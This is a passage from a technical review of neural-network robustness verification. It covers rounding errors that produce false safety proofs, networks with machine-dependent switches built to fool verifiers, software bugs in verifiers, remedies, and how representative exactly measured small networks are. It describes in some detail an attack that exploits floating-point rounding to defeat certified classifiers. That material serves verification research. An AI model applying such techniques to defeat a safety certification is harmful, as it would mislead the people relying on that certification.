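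The attack starts with a test image that MIPVerify has proved safe. It dims the image to the point where MIPVerify would no longer declare it safe if it were about a ten-millionth darker. It then uses the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the correct label's lead closest to zero. Finally, it makes random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel and keeps those that reduce the lead on the implementation under attack, always staying within ε of the dimmed image.

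| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, successes in 32 | CIFAR-10, successes in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, including half of those that used Winograd. Some attempts failed because the verifier timed out before the search was close enough to the edge.

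The 26% success rate applies to images dimmed to the very edge of what the verifier could prove, so it is not an error rate for ordinary test images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found an adversarial example within the certified radius of an unaltered test image, but there the perturbation limit was at the edge of what the method could prove.

Loose bounds give some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones.

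### How many ordinary inputs are at risk

A rough estimate suggests that rounding seldom matters for robust accuracy at a fixed ε. On the two-layer MNIST network that Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured, robust accuracy fell by about 54 percentage points between ε = 0.012 and 0.04. At that average rate, raising ε by 0.000001 changes the answer for about 0.2 images in 10,000. The hardest case that Jia and Rinard broke had a lead of 0.00032 before the random changes. If an image's smallest lead falls steadily from 4 to 0 as ε rises from 0 to 0.04, a lead of 0.00032 corresponds to a change in ε of about 0.000003. Fewer than one image in 10,000 would be that close to the ε at which its answer changes.

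This estimate assumes ordinary weights and images, not ones chosen to cause an error. Searches for minimal distortion always end at the edge, but an error of a few millionths is tiny compared with their usual precision of 0.001 or 0.002.

Borderline answers are more common in practice than this estimate suggests, partly because verifiers often return counterexamples that only just violate the property being checked. A counterexample is an input that violates the property, such as an adversarial example. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers reran every counterexample on their own machines. For the first time in the competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the verifiers twice, once with no tolerance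 and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001.

| Verifier | Accepted proofs, no tolerance | Accepted proofs, with tolerance | Wrong results, no tolerance | Wrong results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
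| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |

The tolerance raised the number of wrong results because it admitted more counterexamples, and any proof that conflicts with an accepted counterexample counts as wrong. The tolerance changed the status of 51 of the 6,432 accepted proofs, or 0.8%. The table leaves out SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not guarantee its "safe" answers. With the tolerance, its wrong results rose from 55 to 437.

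Neither scoring method shows how many proofs are false. An input that counts as a counterexample only with the tolerance may not violate the property in exact arithmetic. But it may also lie next to inputs that clearly violate it, if the verifier stopped at the first point it reached. Many of the problems also don't involve changes to images.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate when they translated networks from an earlier competition into C code and reran the recorded counterexamples. For two of 208 problems with an "unsafe" verdict, none of the counterexamples still worked.

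### Networks built to mislead a verifier

A network's designer can make a rounding error matter as much as they like. Jia and Rinard built a network with one logit fixed at 0.0000001 and another that comes from a ReLU set to stay just off for every allowed input. CROWN proved that the ReLU was always off and the input was safe. In practice, rounding could turn the ReLU on, and the attack succeeded on all five implementations. Multiplying the outputs by ten million would make the tiny logits look normal.

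Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network with a hidden switch that exploits rounding errors in a verifier's solver. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested several verifiers on this network. Three that use an optimisation solver, including MIPVerify, gave wrong answers, but the four that use only bound propagation, or branch and bound on top of it, did not.

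Szász and colleagues then built switches that change a network's output depending on the machine running it. They took the MNIST network whose exact error at ε = 0.1 is 4.38% and added a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit precision and 1 in 64-bit precision. One of these results makes the network give wrong labels, so its accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

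Other switches depended on the order of addition. One was active in five of the eight setups tested. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images from each network. Every configuration detected this last switch, but none detected the precision switch. Six configurations missed a harder order switch, which was active in one of the eight setups, and all ten missed the hardest, which was active in none of the setups. They count missing the hardest switch as a failure too, because some possible order of addition would activate it.

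In these cases, the verifiers' proofs may be correct for the real-number network, but the deployed network behaves differently. This is a serious problem for anyone who certifies networks from strangers, but much less so for researchers who measure networks they trained themselves, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch.

### Programming errors

Some known false proofs have causes other than rounding. Zhou and colleagues trained networks so that attacks would miss 206 adversarial examples, then tested four verifiers on those examples. Three of the verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou) declared some of the vulnerable inputs safe.

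For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the cause was a mistake in a shared software library. Its code for average pooling, which replaces each patch of values with their mean, did not account for overlap between neighbouring patches, so it silently computed wrong bounds when they overlapped. Comparing the two verifiers could easily have missed the mistake, because both relied on this code. The library's developers have since fixed it. Marabou reported 90% of the vulnerable inputs as safe on one vision transformer, a type of neural network, and 100% on another. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver, but the cause is still unknown.

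No verifier gave a false proof on the plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which contain 137 of the hidden examples. Most exact measurements use these kinds of network. However, the test mainly detects large errors. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the bounds in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT too narrow, the first false proof appeared only after the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. The test did not include MIPVerify, which produced many of the exact figures for MNIST.

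The competition now includes problems with known answers. In 2025, one set consisted entirely of networks with hidden counterexamples, and another encoded 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists a residual network among those for the hidden-counterexample problems.

### Remedies and their costs

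Running each adversarial example the verifier reports through the deployed network takes almost no compute and reveals false ones. The replay should use the same machine, precision and batch size as the real system. Replaying cannot detect a false proof of safety.

As a safety margin, a researcher can prove safety at ε = 0.1001 and claim it only at 0.1. At the average rate for the two-layer network above, this would lower certified accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin guarantees nothing without a bound on the possible error. MIPVerify has returned results that were not numbers on networks with many weights removed, and an attacker can scale a network's outputs to exceed any fixed margin.

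**Outward rounding.** The verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the sum at the start, adding the terms as written gives a range of −0.5 to 1.5, which includes both possible results, so the verifier correctly does not give a proof. If it adds the two large terms first, no rounding occurs and the range is the single value 0.5. The verifier then reports the input as safe, but a machine that adds the terms as written gets −0.5.

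Outward rounding therefore works only if the verifier uses the same order and precision as the deployed network, and many machines do not keep to a fixed order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A standard bound from numerical analysis avoids the search. When a program adds n numbers in 32 bits, rounding to the nearest value each time, the error in any order is at most

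(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (sum of the numbers' absolute values).

In the example this is about 6, so a lead of 0.5 is too small to prove anything. Adding such an allowance at every unit would loosen the verifier's bounds, and it would not cover the Winograd convolution algorithm, which does more than reorder the sum.

**Exact arithmetic.** Some MILP solvers can work with exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard expect them to be too slow for neural networks. The result would also apply only to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supports it.

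A more practical option is to restrict the network's values. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every unit's output is a multiple of another, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the rounding error is less than half that product, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple. Binarized networks are an extreme case. Networks restricted in this way are harder to train well.

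General software verifiers can check a network's C code and model every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights. With 15 minutes per program, the verifiers gave a definite answer in 14% of runs. Of these 1,018 answers, 225 (22%) were wrong.

All but ten of the wrong answers were false alarms. The other ten were false proofs, all from one tool. Many errors involved mathematical functions such as the exponential. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, nearly all of two tools' errors on programs that use them disappeared. The 3% therefore doesn't estimate how often neural-network verifiers are wrong. The tested tools also handle only tiny networks. One that made no errors solved 16 of 108 problems on a set of small networks, and ten of those 16 involved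 layers of four units.

Proofs that a separate program can check, like those for binarized networks, would catch programming and solver errors. But each proof has to cover every branch of the search, and β-CROWN sometimes explores more than 200,000 branches. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing methods for producing proofs depend on a particular verifier. Kaulen and colleagues list compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a correct proof covers only the arithmetic it describes, so it would miss a switch in the network that responds to the machine's rounding unless it also modelled that rounding.

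## Are the networks that can be measured exactly typical?

Complete verifiers give exact answers mostly for small networks, or for networks trained or altered to make verification easier. Such networks may differ from others in how robust they are and in how well attacks and certificates work on them. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) went furthest in adapting networks to the verifier. The table compares its small networks with those in four other studies. Studies that measure minimal distances have no fixed ε. The row for Tjeng and colleagues covers only their measurements of robust accuracy.

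| Study | ReLUs per network | Ordinary accuracy | Training | ε | Left out or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 72 | 97% (ordinary network) | Ordinary, adversarial | Minimal distances | 171 of 360 searches |
| Tjeng and colleagues | 400–107,496 | 27–99% | Certified, adversarial | MNIST 0.1–0.4; CIFAR-10 2/255, 8/255 | 0–16% of images |
| Xiao and colleagues | 4,804 or 6,244 | 40–99% | Adversarial, adapted to the verifier | MNIST 0.1–0.3; CIFAR-10 2/255, 8/255 | At most 24% of images |
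| Marro and Lombardi | 100–1,800 | MNIST 84–96%; CIFAR-10 32–56% | Ordinary, adversarial, adapted to the verifier | Minimal distances | 12% of MNIST and 16% of CIFAR-10 results |
| Bosman and colleagues, first 12 networks | 100–3,000 | 76–99.6% | Ordinary | Minimal distances | Misclassified images; 3% of searches inexact |
| Bosman and colleagues, later networks | 512–260,000 | 37–99% | Ordinary, adversarial, certified | Minimal distances | Misclassified images; up to 100% of searches inexact |

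### Small and inaccurate networks

The CIFAR-10 networks that have been measured exactly or nearly exactly are poor classifiers. Marro and Lombardi's networks with ordinary training label 48% to 56% of images correctly, and the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues measured labels 27% correctly. Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, so measuring these networks reveals little about how robust a network can be. At ε = 8/255, the exact or nearly exact robust accuracies in the table are all between 20% and 23%. The much larger network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. That figure is an upper limit, but the true value would be as low as 23% only if AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for about half of all test images.

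Small networks also make certificates look better than they are elsewhere, because certificates tend to get looser with depth unless training keeps them tight.

For attacks, the direction of the bias is unclear. In Marro and Lombardi's MNIST results, the distance found by the pool of seven attacks exceeded the true minimum by an average of 2.0% for networks with 100 ReLUs, 4.2% for 256 and 6.0% for 288. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 2.5%, 2.0% and 2.1% for 464, 980 and 1,800 ReLUs. The excess grew with network size on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and neither set covers a wide enough range of sizes to predict an attack's error on a network with a million ReLUs.

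### Changing a network to measure it

Xiao and colleagues started from an adversarially trained MNIST network and added one change at a time to the training or to the finished network. They tested each version at ε = 0.1. The first row covers 100 images with an hour per image, and the other rows cover the whole test set with two minutes per image.

| Version, each adding one change | Ordinary accuracy | Proved safe | Mean solving time |
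|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 seconds |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 seconds |
| Little-used ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| Stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 seconds |

The penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. It drives many weights to nearly zero, which gives the solver a smaller problem. A ReLU counts as little used if it is either on or off for fewer than 10% of the training images. Xiao and colleagues replace ReLUs that are rarely on with zero, and let the input pass unchanged through those that are rarely off.

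The stability loss targets unstable ReLUs directly. For each ReLU whose input lies between l and u, it adds

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the training loss, with l and u estimated by interval arithmetic. If l = 1 and u = 3, the ReLU is stable and the term is close to −1. If l = −1 and u = 3, the ReLU is unstable and the term is 0.96. Training therefore pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. With a heavier weight on this term, a network had only 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without it, and the solver was 65 times faster, at a cost of one percentage point of ordinary accuracy.

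On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the stability loss affected the proofs but little else. Accuracy under PGD was 95.12% without it and 95.13% with it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it changed the network itself much more.

| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | PGD accuracy | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the stability loss | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| With the stability loss | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

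Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in proved accuracy mainly to faster verification. The robust accuracy of the network trained without the stability loss could be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%, so that network may well be more robust than the one trained with it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. If so, adapting a network to the verifier removes some of the unstable ReLUs it needs to be robust.

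Deleting weights raises the same problem. When Tjeng and colleagues deleted 90% of the first-layer weights of their 500-unit MNIST network, the unresolved share fell from 16.45% to 0.79%, but the proved error rose from 14.36% to 17.97%. Some of that rise could be adversarial examples that the solver had previously run out of time to find. Tjeng and colleagues think the true error probably increased too, at least between 80% and 90% deletion. The sparse network's error is now known to within a percentage point, but this does not narrow the range for the original network.

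Even networks that papers describe simply as adversarially trained may have had this kind of help. Both of Tjeng and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST networks were trained with a penalty on weight size. The one with exact results, which has two layers of 200 units, was also trained at ε = 0.15 and measured at the smaller ε = 0.1.

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, alter a trained network layer by layer, looking for the smallest weights that keep every validation image's label and change no unit's output by more than a set amount. On MNIST, verifiers proved up to 76 times as many images safe on the altered networks as on the originals. The verifiers used relaxations, so the extra proofs could come from tighter bounds, greater robustness or both. Baninajjar and colleagues argue that sparsity also makes the networks more robust, but one cannot infer this from the number of proofs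 alone.

Selecting networks by training method overstates how well certificates work in general, because they leave far fewer safe images uncertified on networks with certified training than on adversarially trained ones. But the PGD attack missed about two thirds of the vulnerable images on Xiao and colleagues' stable MNIST network at ε = 0.3, even though a network with few unstable ReLUs is nearly linear around each image and its gradient should therefore guide attacks well.

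### Images and perturbation limits

Average exclusion rates can hide large differences between networks. On CIFAR-10, Marro and Lombardi's solver proved every distance optimal for one architecture, but for another, with 980 ReLUs, it failed to prove optimality for 44% of the results after ordinary training and 41% after adversarial training.

If attacks do worse on images that are hard for the solver, leaving those images out makes attacks look more accurate than they are. In a rough check using the published figures, the share of results left out has almost no correlation with the attacks' average excess distance across the nine networks for each dataset (−0.13 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10). The CIFAR-10 architecture with no exclusions had a slightly higher average excess than the other two (2.5% compared with about 2.0%). These results are reassuring, but they compare whole networks, so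 they cannot rule out a difference between easy and hard images on the same network.

Studies also treat misclassified images differently. Bosman and colleagues leave them out, which favours inaccurate networks. Marro and Lombardi use the same images for every network and measure the distance at which the network's prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Their averages therefore appear to include misclassified images, which would make up roughly 44% to 68% of the images on CIFAR-10. Misclassified images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so including them probably lowers the average distance.

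When many searches failed on a CIFAR-10 network, Bosman and colleagues chose not to replace the failed images with ones the verifier could handle, because the results would then describe only images that are easy to verify. This kept the sample of images fair but narrowed the sample of networks, since they had to drop all their CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis. They also dropped three of their initial 15 standard MNIST networks because of memory and input errors.

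The choice of ε matters because verification is usually easier at small limits, where attacks and certificates also tend to be more accurate, as they were on the small certified MNIST networks. Results at a limit chosen to make verification easy will therefore usually overstate how accurate both attacks and certificates are at larger limits. Verification is easier still when networks are tested below their training limit, as are the six CIFAR-10 networks that verifier developers reuse. Searching for minimal distances removes the need to choose ε, but it still requires slow queries close to the decision boundary.

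### Why adversarial training helped one verifier and hindered another

Adversarial training made Carlini and colleagues' 72-unit network easier to verify but most of Bosman and colleagues' networks harder. Marro and Lombardi's results agree with those of Carlini and colleagues. Adversarial training raised the share of distances proved optimal by 1 to 11 percentage points on five of their six architectures. On the sixth, the solver had already proved every distance optimal without it.

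Sparser weights could explain why verification became easier on the small networks. Consider a linear network with output w·x. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε can change the output by up to

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

To limit the damage, adversarial training has to shrink this sum, as Xiao and colleagues' weight penalty does. They observed that adversarial training also produced many sparse layers in networks with ReLUs. That sparsity should help both Reluplex and MILP solvers, since both work with linear constraints. But the sparsity from adversarial training alone was not enough for Xiao and colleagues' network of 4,804 ReLUs, where the verifier proved only 19% of images safe.

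A second effect works in the opposite direction. Adversarial training moves the nearest adversarial examples further away, so the search has to settle queries at larger ε, where more ReLUs are unstable. On Bosman and colleagues' two-layer network, where PGD training greatly increased the mean critical ε, average processor time per image rose from 1.1 to 4.7 hours. A network with 72 ReLUs can have at most 72 unstable ones, which limits how much harder its searches can become. Marro and Lombardi trained against fairly small changes (0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), so their searches may not have had to reach much larger ε than before.

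However, distance cannot be the whole explanation. Bosman and colleagues also tested a 5,000-unit convolutional MNIST network trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training.

| Training | Mean critical ε, test images | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.138 | 2.7 hours |
| DiffAI | 0.149 | 0.8 hours |
| PGD | 0.159 | 10.1 hours |

The three networks have similar mean critical ε values, but verification took almost four times as long on the PGD-trained network as on the ordinarily trained one, and a third as long on the DiffAI-trained one. The PGD-trained network's true distances may be longer than those in the table, because nearly all its searches were inexact. Still, the comparison between DiffAI and ordinary training shows that training can make a network easier to verify without bringing its adversarial examples closer.

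The most likely explanation is that sparsity matters most in very small networks and the growing number of unstable ReLUs in larger ones. This is a conjecture, because the studies also used different verifiers, time limits and training limits. Running one verifier on networks of several sizes, each trained with and without PGD at the same ε, would test this explanation.

### From small networks to large ones

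Carlini and colleagues knew that their proof covered only a small network, but they argued that a defense that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can detect the failure. If they are right, a defense that passes on a small dataset is more likely to work on a large one.

Failing a test on a small network is weak evidence against a defense, because the defense may need a larger one. Adversarial training, for example, needs a network with enough capacity, meaning enough units and weights to fit a complicated function. Mądry and colleagues found that some very small networks trained this way gave every image the same label. A researcher who had tested adversarial training only on one of those networks would have rejected a defense that works well on larger ones. This does not contradict Carlini and colleagues, whose argument concerns defenses that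 fail on large problems.

A counterexample would be a defense that works on a small problem and fails on a large one. Rounding pixels is a plausible candidate. It removes small changes to most MNIST pixels, which are almost black or almost white, but many pixels in a photograph lie near a rounding boundary, where a small change can alter the rounded value. A verifier could correctly prove that rounding helps on MNIST, but this would be little evidence that it helps on photographs.

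Rankings of defenses can also change between datasets. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best certified networks are provably slightly more robust than a PGD-trained one, but on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 they are probably less robust.

Measuring a defense on networks of increasing size would be more informative than a single small test, but exact verification soon becomes too slow. Xiao and colleagues trained a larger version of their stable MNIST network for ε = 0.3. Its PGD accuracy was 93.25%, higher than the small network's 92.05%, but its proved accuracy was only 59.60%, compared with 80.68%. The larger network's proved figure covers only the first 1,000 images, but that cannot explain a gap of 21 points. With two minutes per image, the verifier could not determine whether the extra capacity had made the network more robust.

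### The largest networks with nearly exact answers

The largest network in the table with a nearly exact robust accuracy is still Tjeng and colleagues' residual network, which has 107,496 ReLUs and leaves 0.31% of images undecided. Later certified training made nearly exact measurement possible on TinyImageNet, where the seven-layer network trained with interval bounds leaves almost no images undecided but has an ordinary accuracy of only 27%. More accurate certified networks, such as those trained with AD-CERT, leave up to a few percent of images undecided.

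Some verifiers, such as BICCOS, can handle larger networks on selected competition problems, but those results do not give robust accuracy over a whole test set. The size limit can be much lower when training does not make the network easier to verify. On a PGD-trained traffic-sign network with 221,000 units, all of Bosman and colleagues' searches for a critical ε were inexact.

For larger networks, researchers mostly report accuracy under AutoAttack or a wider set of attacks, since certified accuracy is often too low to be useful on networks not trained for certification. Researchers who need a more precise measurement can apply the same defense to a smaller network, or retrain or prune the large one until a verifier can handle it. In both cases, the exact result is for a different network from the one they wanted to measure.
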